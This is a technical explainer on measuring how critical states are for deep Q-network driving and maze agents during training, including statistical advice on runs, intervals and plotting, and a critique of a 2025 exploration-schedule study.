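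Highway-env's five actions don't include a wild turn, but weighting them equally can count the same behaviour more than once. For a car in the rightmost lane at 30 metres per second, "idle", "lane right" and "faster" all keep it in its lane at the same speed. If braking is the only safe choice, the variance is 0.16 D², whereas counting each distinct behaviour once would give 0.22 D². This doesn't distort the curve for one fixed scene, but it makes comparisons between scenes less exact.

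Spielberg and Azaria's remedy is to weight each action by the probability that the agent takes it. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses this weighted variance for language models that reason in steps. It equals the average squared *advantage*, where an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average value of the policy in that state. For two actions, one of them with probability p, and a gap of Δ between their values, it comes to

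p · (1 − p) · Δ².

As the probability p of the rare action approaches zero, the variance also approaches zero, however disastrous that action would be. This is the desired result on the empty road, since a competent driver never wrenches the wheel.

Weighting the variance by the agent's action probabilities would make it misleading for tracking training. In the state with one good action, an ε-greedy agent takes a bad action with probability 0.8ε. At ε = 1 the weighted variance is 4, the same as the unweighted variance. At ε = 0.01, the lowest exploration rate in the 2025 study, it is about 0.2. The exploration schedule would thus lower the curve by 95 per cent even if no Q-value changed. Equal weights are the better choice because the test is meant to reveal whether the network still separates safe actions from dangerous ones that the agent no longer takes.

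Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection to them in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, a study of robot arms. They argue that sensitivity to arbitrary actions differs from vulnerability to the small errors a trained robot is likely to make. Their measure, SCRIM, is the largest increase in the risk of failure that a small, bounded change to the demonstrated action can cause. To find that change, they train an adversary to disturb the robot.

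During a demonstration where the arm picks up a hammer, SCRIM peaked just before the grasp, when the gripper has to line up with the handle. The variance and best minus average both missed that phase. Ciftci and colleagues then retrained robots on four simulated tasks, giving more weight to the states that were critical by each measure. The average success rate was 61.5 per cent with SCRIM, 49.2 with the variance and 46.0 with best minus average, compared with 48.5 with no weighting.

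Those numbers are evidence against using the variance for continuous control, where most randomly chosen arm movements are absurd. They are less relevant to a highway agent, whose five actions are all ones a driver might plausibly take. The comparison also put the variance at some disadvantage, because Ciftci and colleagues trained the Q-network used to compute it on the robot's own attempts at the task, which probably included few of the actions that the variance averages over. They point out that a measure that averages over all actions needs accurate Q-values for all of them, and that applies to highway agents too.

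### Continuous actions

An agent that controls the steering angle and throttle directly has infinitely many actions, so the tester has to sample them. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, Karino and colleagues drew 1,000 actions uniformly from the allowed range and computed the variance of their Q-values. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the range into a finite set of actions instead.

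Sampling also adds some error. If 1 per cent of the range is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten dangerous actions, give or take three, and the variance shifts by roughly 30 per cent from one sample to the next. The tester can keep this variation out of her curve by using the same 1,000 actions at every checkpoint.

The difference in value between the best and worst actions tends to grow with the sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme action. The difference between the best and second-best actions becomes meaningless, because some other action is always almost identical to the best one.

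### Agents without Q-values

Some training methods produce a policy and an estimate V(s) of each state's value, but no Q-values. If the simulator can restore a saved state, the tester can try each action for one step and compute

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · V(s′),

averaging over several attempts if the traffic is random. Huang and colleagues mention this route, and *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an undiscounted version for the game Pac-Man.

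If there is no value estimate either, she can freeze the policy and train a new Q-network on its drives, as Ciftci and colleagues did for their comparison. She would have to repeat this for every checkpoint, and the new network would estimate what is at stake under that policy without showing what the agent itself has retained.

The entropy of the policy takes less computation to measure. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, use it to choose when their explanations branch off from what the agent did. Like Huang and colleagues, they treat low entropy as a sign of importance. *CARL* (2025), which trains agents only on their critical decisions, instead uses high entropy as the sign, after finding clearly higher entropy in critical states than in others. *DiVeR* (2026) similarly measures how far a robot policy's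 sampled actions diverge, and reports that this divergence correlates with criticality measured by rollouts.

On the three states in the table, the two conventions give opposite rankings. Part of the disagreement comes from how the policies were trained. Huang and colleagues used a method that rewards an agent for acting as randomly as it can without doing much worse at the task, so its policy stays random where little is at stake and becomes nearly deterministic where a mistake would matter. Ordinary training gives no such incentive, so a policy may be nearly deterministic almost everywhere, or random where the decision is hard.

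The rest of the disagreement is about what criticality should mean. Li proves that if returns lie between 0 and 1, the probability-weighted variance can't exceed a simple measure of how spread out the policy is. By that definition, a state in which the policy has settled on one action can't be very critical, whereas with equal weights it can be, because the other actions still count. Li also notes that a policy may spread its choices over several actions of equal value, in which case the choice among them doesn't matter.

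Entropy is a poor measure for tracking criticality during training. Policies usually become more decisive as they learn, and the resulting low entropy would make even harmless scenes look increasingly critical. Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable than entropy, even with their special training method. The policies they trained could raise their entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as how it clips actions outside the permitted range.

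### Variance caused by uncertain estimates

The derivation by Karino and colleagues applies to correct Q-values, but a checkpoint provides only estimates. A high variance may therefore just reflect the network's uncertainty. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose each of the five estimates is off by an independent random error with variance τ². On average, the computed criticality is then

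true variance + 0.8 τ².

If all five actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.2, the expected score is 4.0, as high as for the state with one good action. An error that shifts all five estimates equally does not change the score. Li describes the same upward bias in estimates made from rollouts, where the spread between repeated attempts shows how much to subtract. A single network gives only one estimate per action, with no indication of how large its error is.

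In highway-env, the duplicated actions allow a partial check of the network's Q-values. When the car is in the rightmost lane, "lane right" and "idle" have the same true Q-value, so any difference between the network's two estimates is error. A large difference suggests that the whole score may be unreliable. A small difference is only weak evidence that the score is sound, since the network may be accurate about idling but badly wrong about actions the agent has hardly tried. With several runs, the tester can also average each action's Q-value across them before computing the variance, which partly cancels errors that differ from run to run.

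Ciftci and colleagues tested how much poor estimates degrade their own measure, SCRIM. They let the adversary disturb the robot only at moments that SCRIM rated as critical, and compared the damage with that from randomly timed disturbances. With the finished networks, the targeted disturbances cut the success rate by 13 to 20 percentage points, at least twice as much as random timing did. With networks saved halfway through training, they did no more damage than randomly timed ones on three of the four tasks, but on the hammer task they worked as well as with the finished networks. The adversary was only half trained too, so weaker attacks may account for some of the failure, but criticality estimates from early checkpoints are clearly less reliable than those from late ones.

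Errors in a criticality measure can also make a dangerous scene look harmless. Grushin and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly evaluated these measures by disturbing an agent at the moments with the highest scores and recording the damage. That procedure exposes false alarms but tends to miss critical moments with low scores, which matter most to a tester who sees the criticality curve fall. Detecting them requires an independent measurement such as true criticality.

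## Scoring the checkpoints and drawing the curve

To score the checkpoints, the tester saves each scene's observation table once and gives it to every checkpoint of every run, without training them further.

```
for each scene k:
    build the scene and save its observation table o[k]

for each run i and each checkpoint j:
    load the network that run i had at checkpoint j
    for each scene k:
        q[i, j, k] = the network's five outputs for o[k]
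        C[i, j, k] = the variance of those five numbers

for each scene k:
    for each checkpoint j:
        average C[i, j, k] over the runs i and compute its spread
    plot the average and the spread against training time
    plot each run's own curve as a thin line behind them
```

Five runs with 20 checkpoints each and four scenes give 400 scores.

To keep the checkpoints' scores comparable, the tester should reuse the saved table instead of rebuilding the scene each time, because the simulator may add something random. If the training software rescaled the observations with running averages, she has to save those averages with each checkpoint and apply them when scoring it, because each network learned from numbers on its own scale. A DQN checkpoint in Stable-Baselines3 contains both the network that picks the agent's actions and an older copy that supplies the training targets. She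 should score the first.

### What to log during training

The curve can show that criticality fell but not why, so the tester also needs a record of what the agent was doing at the time.

| Quantity | What to record | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate | ε at each checkpoint, separately for each run | Did the fall follow the end of exploration? |
| Reward | Reward during training, and in ordinary test drives without random actions | Did the agent drive worse when criticality fell? |
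| Visits to similar states | Steps that resemble the scene, counted by action | Did the agent still meet this danger, and what did it try? |
| Buffer contents | Similar steps in the replay buffer, and how many ended in a crash | Was the network still training on the consequences of mistakes? |
| Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps, and whether the last action was random | Did the agent crash by choice or through exploration? |

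Training reward and test reward need separate records because training reward can rise without any learning. As ε falls, the agent takes fewer random actions and crashes less often, even if its network stays the same. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a common error to use reward from separate test drives, with learning paused, to draw conclusions about reward during learning.

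Counting visits requires a rule for which situations resemble the scene, such as those with a slower car less than three seconds ahead and no free lane to the left. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues counted visits and actions in their maze, where the critical region is a fixed place, but they report no such counts for the highway.

The simplest solution is to store every step of training. Highway-env's default observation is a table of five rows and five columns, so 50,000 steps produce 1.25 million numbers, or about 5 megabytes per run. The tester can then change her rule without training again and work out what was in the replay buffer at any checkpoint.

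### Episodes or steps

The 2025 study plots criticality against episodes. Episodes get longer as the agent learns to avoid crashes, so later episodes contain more training steps than earlier ones. An agent that crashes after 10 steps completes 100 episodes in 1,000 steps, while one that always survives the full 40 seconds needs 4,000 steps. If criticality takes 8,000 steps to disappear, the fall spans 800 episodes for the first agent but only 200 for the second. A late fall therefore looks steeper on the plot than an equal early fall over the same number of steps.

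Averaging over runs adds a second problem, because runs can contain different numbers of episodes. The study trained each agent for 50,000 steps, which is enough for only 1,250 full-length episodes, but its plots extend to 2,000. Crashes end episodes early, so a run with fewer crashes uses up its steps in fewer episodes and has no later checkpoints. The right-hand end of an averaged curve could therefore come only from the runs that crashed most. The paper doesn't explain how it handled runs of different lengths.

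Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting against steps, so that every agent has had the same amount of experience at each point on the axis. To compare her curve with those of the 2025 study, a tester can print the average episode number along the top edge.

### Checkpoint spacing and smoothing

A DQN's behaviour can change a lot from one checkpoint to the next. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports test scores for 501 checkpoints per run. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the scores of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the variant and the task. For the paper's own method, the figure was at most 0.6. These scores measure behaviour rather than criticality, but a DQN's behaviour follows directly from its Q-values, so criticality may well fluctuate too. With a checkpoint every 100 episodes,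 as in the 2025 study, a chance dip at one checkpoint can look like the start of a decline.

Saving a checkpoint every 500 steps gives 100 checkpoints in a 50,000-step run. It also gives more detail early on, when exploration changes fastest. By default, Stable-Baselines3 lowers ε over the first 5,000 steps of such a run, which would contain ten checkpoints. Saving one every 100 episodes would give two in the same period if episodes averaged 25 steps.

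A moving average over about five neighbouring checkpoints removes most of the jitter. The tester should centre it on each checkpoint and smooth the reward curve the same way. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues smoothed their highway reward over 200 episodes. If they averaged the preceding 200, as moving averages usually do, their reward curve lags about 100 episodes behind the agent's actual performance. That lag is a whole checkpoint interval, so a reader could misjudge whether reward or criticality changed first.

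Smoothing preserves long-term differences between runs but affects the spread. If the tester smooths each run before computing the spread, the band mostly shows these lasting differences, but if she smooths only the finished curve, the band also includes short-term jitter. Either is acceptable as long as she states in the caption which she did.

### One state or a whole drive

Scoring only the opening state gives every checkpoint the same input. If the tester instead let each checkpoint drive on from the scene and averaged its criticality over the whole drive, the result would depend on where the car went. An agent that brakes at once gets a low average because it spends most of the drive in harmless traffic, while one that crashes after two seconds is averaged over dangerous states only. Criticality would appear to fall as the driving improved, even if the network's estimates for the dangerous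 states never changed.

Scoring only the opening state can also miss the moment when the choice of action matters most. In a scene that starts with a large gap, that moment may come two or three seconds later. A good compromise is to take one safe drive from the search that showed the scene was fair, save the observation table at each second, and score all of these tables at every checkpoint. The inputs stay fixed, and the tester gets one curve for each second of the drive. The later curves warrant more caution, because an agent that escapes by a different route may rarely visit those states.

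### Averaging over runs

For each scene, write Cᵢⱼ for the criticality of run i at checkpoint j, and m for the number of runs. The EC-plot in the 2025 study shows the mean and the variance over runs:

μⱼ = (1/m) · Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ

Vⱼ = (1/m) · Σᵢ (Cᵢⱼ − μⱼ)²

Criticality is itself a variance, taken over the five actions of one network. Vⱼ is the variance of those variances, taken over the runs.

Suppose five runs score 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.59 at one checkpoint. Their mean is 0.20, their median 0.11 and their variance 0.038. That variance looks negligible on an axis that ends at 0.5, like the one in the study's first highway plot. A band extending 0.038 above and below the mean would run from 0.16 to 0.24 and contain none of the five scores.

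The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.195, almost as large as the mean. The variance looks much smaller because it is in squared units, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. If every reward were ten times larger, the criticality scores would be a hundred times larger, with a mean of 20, a standard deviation of 19.5 and a variance of 382. Readers therefore need to take the square root of the variance before they can judge how closely the runs agree.

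### How little five runs settle

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is

μ ± t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation computed with a divisor of m − 1, and t is 2.78 for five runs. In the example, s is 0.219 and the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.47. The true average over all the runs that this training method could produce might be close to zero or more than twice the observed mean.

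The spread is even less certain. The unbiased estimate of the variance is 0.048, and the 95 per cent interval extends from 0.36 to 8.3 times that value, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.63. A narrow band from five runs is therefore weak evidence that the true spread is small.

Some papers, including *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), replace t with 1.96, the value for large samples. With five runs, that would shrink the interval to between 0.01 and 0.39, and intervals computed this way contain the true mean only about 88 per cent of the time.

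More runs help a great deal at first and then more slowly. The table assumes that s stays at 0.219.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the variance, as a multiple of its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 0.54 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | ± 0.27 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | ± 0.16 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | ± 0.10 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 30 | ± 0.08 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *CRAX*, a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so they settled on ten.

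Ten runs may still be too few for a DQN, because its results are often far from normally distributed. Patterson and colleagues studied one task in which about 5 per cent of DQN runs failed badly. Ten runs have about a 60 per cent chance of including none of these failures, and the average then looks too good and the spread too small. They needed about 20 runs for accurate intervals and 30 to estimate the mean well. They caution that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are very skewed.

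The example has the same problem. The lower end of its interval is negative, which is impossible for criticality, so the assumption of normality clearly fails. If the tester had trained only the four low-scoring agents, she would have reported a mean of 0.10 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.13, and been confident in the result. If one run in five scores high, there is a 33 per cent chance that a set of five runs will include no high-scoring run.

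Comparing two training methods takes more runs still. With the usual settings (5 per cent significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), each method needs about

15.7 · σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works through a case with σ = 0.05. A difference of 0.05 takes 16 runs per method and a difference of 0.02 takes 99. In the driving example, with σ at 0.219, the tester would need 19 runs per method to detect a difference of 0.2, and 75 to detect a difference of 0.1. The 2025 study compared its two exploration schedules with five runs each.

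Other recent work uses many more runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50 per method, and *When Do Options Help?* (2026) uses 50 for neural networks and 350 for simpler agents that store their values in tables. A highway run of 50,000 steps is short for the field, so most testers should be able to do 20 or 30. Adding scenes can't replace adding runs, because each network is scored on all four scenes, and one that has lost the ability to handle one danger may well have lost it for the others. Five runs on four scenes therefore don't amount to twenty independent results.

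The tester also shouldn't drop a run because it looks odd. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known five-run experiment with 30 runs and found more variation than the original paper had reported. They came closest to the published curves when they deliberately kept only the best five runs, which they describe as bad practice.

### Bands and intervals

A shaded band around a curve can mean several different things. The standard deviation describes how much the runs differ, whereas a confidence interval describes how well the tester knows their average. As she adds runs, the interval shrinks towards zero but the standard deviation settles at its true value. For the five runs in the example, the usual choices give very different bands:

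| Band | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± variance | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.395 |
| 20th to 80th percentile | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| 95% interval for the mean, assuming normality | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Lowest to highest run | 0.08 | 0.59 |

A *percentile band* shows where the middle runs lie. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues used the 20th to 80th percentiles for their exploration and reward curves, though not for criticality. With five runs, the band depends on how the software interpolates between them. The 80th percentile of 0.214 comes from a common rule that goes a fifth of the way from the second-highest run, at 0.12, to the highest, at 0.59. A different rule would put the top of the band at 0.12, and the mean of 0.20 would then lie outside it.

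A *bootstrap interval* does not assume normality. The computer draws five runs at random from the five available, with repeats allowed, and computes their mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the means. The tester should draw whole runs, keeping each run's scores for all scenes and checkpoints together, because scores from the same run are not independent.

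Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default, but it can't make up for missing runs. In the example, about a third of the draws leave out the run at 0.59, and no draw can include a kind of run that never occurred. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs. They got good intervals from ten runs per task, but only by pooling runs across 26 games. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, adds that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

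Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. They designed it for scores pooled over many tasks, where a few extreme games can dominate an ordinary mean. It would be a mistake for this test, because leaving out the highest and lowest of the five runs gives 0.11 and removes from the plot the only agent that still separates good actions from bad ones. Patterson and colleagues raise a similar objection to the interquartile mean when the extreme runs are real failures of the algorithm.

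A *tolerance interval* is a range that should contain a stated share of future runs, which is useful to someone who will put one trained network in a car. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) uses such intervals for DQN, together with the curve of the median run, the one whose overall score ranks in the middle. The intervals require many runs. Without assumptions about the distribution, a tester needs at least 46 to be 95 per cent confident that the range from the lowest to the highest score covers 90 per cent of future runs. With five runs, her confidence would be 8 per cent.

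Plotting every run as a thin line, with the mean drawn on top, is the most honest way to show so few runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend looking at individual runs in any case, and Agarwal and colleagues urge publishing the results of every run so that others can analyse them. From about 20 runs onwards, the lines start to hide each other, so the tester can instead draw a percentile band for the runs and a bootstrap interval for the mean, and put the individual curves in an appendix.

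Each of these intervals applies to only one checkpoint. Four scenes with 20 checkpoints each give 80 intervals, and at 95 per cent confidence about four of them will miss the true value even if their assumptions hold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises correcting for the number of comparisons. A tester can avoid most of the problem by deciding before training which two stretches of the curve to compare.

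### What a wide spread can hide

A wide band may mean that the runs are scattered evenly around the mean or that they have split into two groups. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents to drive a weak car up a hill. The average score was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and some around −250, so the average described neither group well.

The five driving agents may have split in the same way. Suppose that at an earlier checkpoint they scored 0.40, 0.42, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.59, in the same order as before. Four agents have since lost 0.30 each, about three quarters of their criticality, and the fifth is unchanged. The mean has fallen from 0.44 to 0.20, which could be mistaken for a moderate decline in all five.

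Because the same agents appear at both checkpoints, the tester can compute each agent's drop and then average the drops. The average drop is 0.24, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.41. This interval excludes zero, even though the intervals for the two means, 0.33 to 0.55 and −0.07 to 0.47, overlap. The assumption of normality is again doubtful, but comparing each agent with itself is much more precise because it ignores how much the agents differed to begin with.

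She can also count the agents that kept their criticality, for example those that ended with at least half of their earlier score. Here one of the five agents did, and a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, puts the true share between 4 and 62 per cent. Five runs are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but too few to estimate precisely how often.

Averaging runs that peak at different times can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a fall in criticality. For example, criticality in each of five runs might rise steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 200 episodes and then fall back to 0 over the next 200, with peaks at episodes 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400. Between the first peak and the last, whenever one run is falling, the next is rising by the same amount, so the mean stays at 0.10. The averaged curve shows low but lasting criticality over those 800 episodes, although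 every agent learned the danger and then completely unlearned it.

Individual curves show this at once. With many runs, the tester can shift each curve so that the peaks line up before averaging. But the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. If a run's true criticality is constant and its 20 checkpoints vary randomly around it, the highest will be nearly two standard deviations above the average, and the curve will seem to fall afterwards. Smoothing the curves first reduces this effect. Aligning them by exploration rate avoids it, because the tester then chooses the reference point without looking at criticality. Aligning by exploration rate is especially useful with the 2025 study's adaptive schedule, where ε falls at a different time in each run.

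## What the published experiments found

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues compared a fixed and an adaptive schedule for lowering the exploration rate ε, first in a simple maze and then on the highway. Criticality rose and later fell under the fixed schedule but mostly persisted under the adaptive one. They attribute the difference to how varied the agents' experience was, but that explanation fits their maze data poorly.

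### The two exploration schedules

The fixed schedule lowers ε according to how much of the training is over. On the highway, the formula is

ε = max(εₘᵢₙ, εₘₐₓ · e^(−λ(1 − p)))

where p is the share of training still to come, which falls from 1 to 0. The exploration rate therefore starts at εₘₐₓ and shrinks until it reaches εₘᵢₙ. The constant λ sets the speed, and the paper doesn't give its value. With the study's highway limits of 1.0 and 0.01, λ = 4.6 would bring ε to its minimum at the very end of training, and λ = 9.2 would do so halfway through. For the maze, the paper mentions only a fixed exponential decay.

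The adaptive schedule depends on reward:

εᵢ = max(εₘᵢₙ, λ · εᵢ₋₁) if Rᵢ > Bᵢ₋₁

εᵢ = min(εᵢ₋₁, εᵢ₋₁ / λ) otherwise

Rᵢ is the average reward up to episode i, and Bᵢ₋₁ is the best such average before it. The multiplier λ must be below 1 for ε to fall. Dividing εᵢ₋₁ by λ then gives a larger number, so the minimum of the two is εᵢ₋₁. As printed, the rule lowers ε when the average reward reaches a new best and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It never raises ε, even when the agent gets stuck. This matches the paper's description of a step-like curve that drops only when reward improves.

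If Rᵢ averages all episodes so far, as the paper's wording suggests, it can also keep reaching new bests after the agent has stopped improving. Suppose an agent earns 10 per episode for 100 episodes and 20 per episode from then on. The average keeps rising towards 20 but never reaches it, so every further episode sets a new best and lowers ε. At λ = 0.99, ε would fall from 1.0 to 0.01 in 459 such episodes.

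The researchers expected the adaptive schedule to encourage exploration in critical states, but neither formula includes the state. At any given moment, the agent is therefore as likely to act randomly on an empty road as just behind a slower car.

### The maze

The maze is a square, 10 units on each side. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. A column of cliffs in the middle has one gap, 0.3 units high. Each action moves the agent 0.5 units up, down, left or right. The agent receives a reward of −1 for entering a cliff and +10 for reaching the goal. The layout comes from the 121-cell maze that Karino and colleagues used, but positions are continuous.

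Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues trained five agents with each schedule for 2,000 episodes of up to 5,000 steps. They kept ε between 0.9 and 0.01, used a replay buffer of 50,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 episodes.

The correct Q-values in the gap are easy to work out. A vertical move is longer than the gap is high, so up and down always end on a cliff. Ignoring the discount, an agent that can reach the goal should value right and left at 10 and up and down at −1, which gives a variance of about 30. These values stay the same as long as the agent keeps reaching the goal. A large fall in the variance in the gap would therefore mean that the network's estimates are wrong, whereas on the highway the correct values can change as the agent's later driving changes.

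The published evidence that criticality can fall during training consists of heatmaps of the maze after 200, 500, 1,200 and 1,900 episodes. The gap and its surroundings lose their criticality under the fixed schedule but keep it under the adaptive one. Each schedule's heatmaps come from a single run, and the paper doesn't explain how the authors chose it or show the other eight runs. The heatmaps are also normalised, so the gap could have faded because the variance grew somewhere else.

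The authors then looked for differences between the schedules that might explain the heatmaps. Reward levelled off at around episode 1,200 under both, with no significant difference. The number of visits to the gap was also similar, at 5,700 ± 315 per run under the fixed schedule and 6,033 ± 224 under the adaptive one. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a t-test with five runs per schedule gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the 6 per cent difference could easily be due to chance. The authors reasonably conclude that neither performance nor the number of visits explains the loss.

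The fixed-schedule agents spread their choices more evenly over the four actions than the adaptive agents, which strongly preferred right and left. The fixed-schedule agents also kept choosing up and down until about episode 750. The plotted action counts seem to cover only the gap, because they all average below 10 per action per episode, while a full trip to the goal takes about 40 moves.

### The highway

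The highway experiment again used five agents per schedule, with ε between 1.0 and 0.01, and tested them on the four hand-made scenarios. Under the fixed schedule, criticality in all four scenarios rose steeply until about episode 1,000 and then fell. The table shows how each curve changed.

| Scenario | Way out | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtake on the right, or pass slowly between the cars ahead | Peaks near episode 900, then declines gradually | Falls after episode 1,500 |
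| 2 | Pass between the cars ahead | Drops sharply after episode 1,000, with fluctuations | Rises gradually |
| 3 | Overtake on the right, or slow down | Declines gradually | Rises gradually |
| 4 | Pass between the cars ahead without slowing down | Drops sharply after episode 1,000, with fluctuations | Rises sharply, with a wide spread between runs |

Both groups earned similar rewards by the end. Under the fixed schedule, reward was still improving while criticality fell, so the authors warn of policies that perform well but ignore criticality. Reward also varied more between runs under this schedule. The authors attribute this to ε decaying identically in every run, which they think led to differences in the variety of experience. It is unclear why an identical schedule would make the runs differ more.

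"Perform well" may overstate the agents' results. The reward axis labels stop at 27.5, so the smoothed averages stayed below 30. With highway-env's default settings, a car that survives the full 40 seconds earns at least 26.7, and one that holds 25 metres per second in a middle lane earns about 33. If the study used those defaults, its agents either drove slowly or still crashed fairly often. A run with 2,000 episodes in 50,000 steps averaged 25 seconds per episode, so many episodes must have ended in a crash, though most of these crashes may have happened early in training.

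The paper reports no crash rates, either in ordinary traffic or in the four scenarios. The authors scored the networks on the opening scenes but give no results from letting the cars drive on, so readers can't tell whether the adaptive agents got through the scenarios more often than the fixed-schedule agents, or whether the fixed-schedule agents began to crash there after episode 1,000. Grushin and colleagues had already proposed measuring true criticality with rollouts, which would have shown whether the higher variance matched it. The paper reports neither check, so its recommendation of the adaptive agents for real driving depends on assuming that higher variance means a safer car.

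Five runs per schedule are also very few for this comparison. If criticality collapsed in all five fixed-schedule runs and one adaptive run, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a p-value of 0.048. If it collapsed in two adaptive runs, the p-value would be 0.17. The paper doesn't report how many runs collapsed or any significance test on criticality. In scenario 4 the adaptive runs clearly differed from each other, so one or two of them may have produced most of the rise in the average.

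The fall under the fixed schedule looks like the most solid part of the result. It appeared in all four scenarios and varied little between runs in scenario 1, although all four curves come from the same five networks. Scenario 1 is evidence that the adaptive schedule doesn't reliably prevent a fall. The adaptive schedule may only have delayed the fall there, and its curves for the other scenarios could also have fallen if training had continued.

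### Does varied experience preserve criticality?

Under the authors' hypothesis, agents need to visit critical states often and vary their actions there. In the maze, the agents that lost criticality and those that kept it visited these states almost equally often. Contrary to what the hypothesis would suggest, the agents that lost criticality had tried the fatal actions more often, while those that kept it had mostly avoided them.

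The authors respond that the diversity has to be targeted. Moving left and right keeps the agent alive in the gap, so it can explore the critical region for longer, while a vertical move ends the episode. But a strong preference for two of four actions would normally count as a lack of diversity. The hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if even and uneven spreads of actions can both count as diverse, depending on which agent kept its criticality.

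There is a better argument for the idea than the one in the paper. The Q-value of a fatal action is easy to learn because the episode ends and the training target is always −1. The value of a safe action is harder to learn because it depends on everything that happens afterwards. An agent that spends longer near the gap without dying might therefore learn the safe values more accurately, which would widen the difference between the values of safe and fatal actions. This could explain why criticality rises, but not why it would later disappear in agents that went on reaching the goal just as often.

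The amount of random exploration doesn't explain the results either. In the maze, ε fell faster under the adaptive schedule, so those agents took fewer random actions. The paper says the same schedule extended exploration on the highway. Yet criticality mostly lasted under the adaptive schedule in both environments. The paper acknowledges the faster fall in the maze but cites the adaptive agents' longer episodes as a sign of more exploration. Those episodes might equally have been longer because the agents avoided the cliffs. The paper gives no counts of visits or actions for the highway.

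Forgetting is another possible explanation, but the adaptive agents had even less experience of vertical moves in the gap than the fixed-schedule agents did. The fixed-schedule agents largely stopped making these moves at about episode 750, and their networks might then have forgotten what the moves lead to. Once ε reaches 0.01 under either schedule, an agent that knows the way makes a fatal move in the gap about once in 200 visits, because half of its random actions there are vertical. At the study's average of about three visits per episode, that is about one fatal move every 70 episodes.

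Old mistakes can influence training as long as they remain in the replay buffer. The maze buffer could hold about 1,250 successful trips of 40 moves, but ten episodes that ran to the 5,000-step limit would have replaced everything in it. The paper doesn't report episode lengths or what was in the buffer. It also doesn't give the size of the highway buffer, which could matter a great deal, since *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found high and unstable forgetting in experiments with small buffers. If the highway buffer was Stable-Baselines3's default size of a million steps, the agents would have kept all their experience, so the loss of old examples couldn't be the cause.

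In Karino and colleagues' original maze, by contrast, the agent still had its highest variance in the gap after 100,000 steps, when exploration had almost stopped in most of the maze. The agent stored its Q-values in a table, where an entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that cell, whereas training a neural network on one situation can change its estimates for others. The comparison is loose, because Karino and colleagues also normalised their values and used different rewards, but it suggests that the end of exploration alone may not be enough to erase criticality.

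The authors concede that the effect of an exploration strategy can depend on the environment and the training. The two groups' curves differed on the highway, but the experiments don't show that diverse experience caused the difference. Testing that would require varying the agents' experience in critical states while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Earlier measurements during training

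The paper's claim to be the first to track criticality during training needs some qualification, because Karino and colleagues made a related comparison in their 2020 paper, which supplied the maze.

Karino and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent starts to learn quickly once it recognises the most important states. They trained an agent on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and saved the Q-network throughout training and every state the agent visited. Afterwards, they used each saved network to compute the variance of every saved state and listed the ten states with the highest variance. They did this at 10,000-step intervals over two million steps of training, producing about 200 lists.

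They then compared each list with the final one. Let dₜ be the smallest distance between any state on the list at step t and any state on the final list, and dₘₐₓ the largest value of dₜ during the run. The *match ratio* is

mₜ = 1 − dₜ / dₘₐₓ

and it approaches 1 when at least one of the ten states closely resembles one of the final ten. In the two examples they published, reward shot up shortly after the match ratio rose. Karino and colleagues suggest that the agent had "got the knack" of walking, but they saw this pattern in only some of their agents and don't report how many.

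Like any ranking, the match ratio reflects where criticality is highest but not how high it is. A single good match is also enough for a high ratio, even if the other nine states have nothing in common with the final list. Most importantly, the method assumes that the final network is correct. If the final network had stopped identifying a critical state, earlier networks that still identified it would get a low match ratio, as if they had not yet learned which states were critical.

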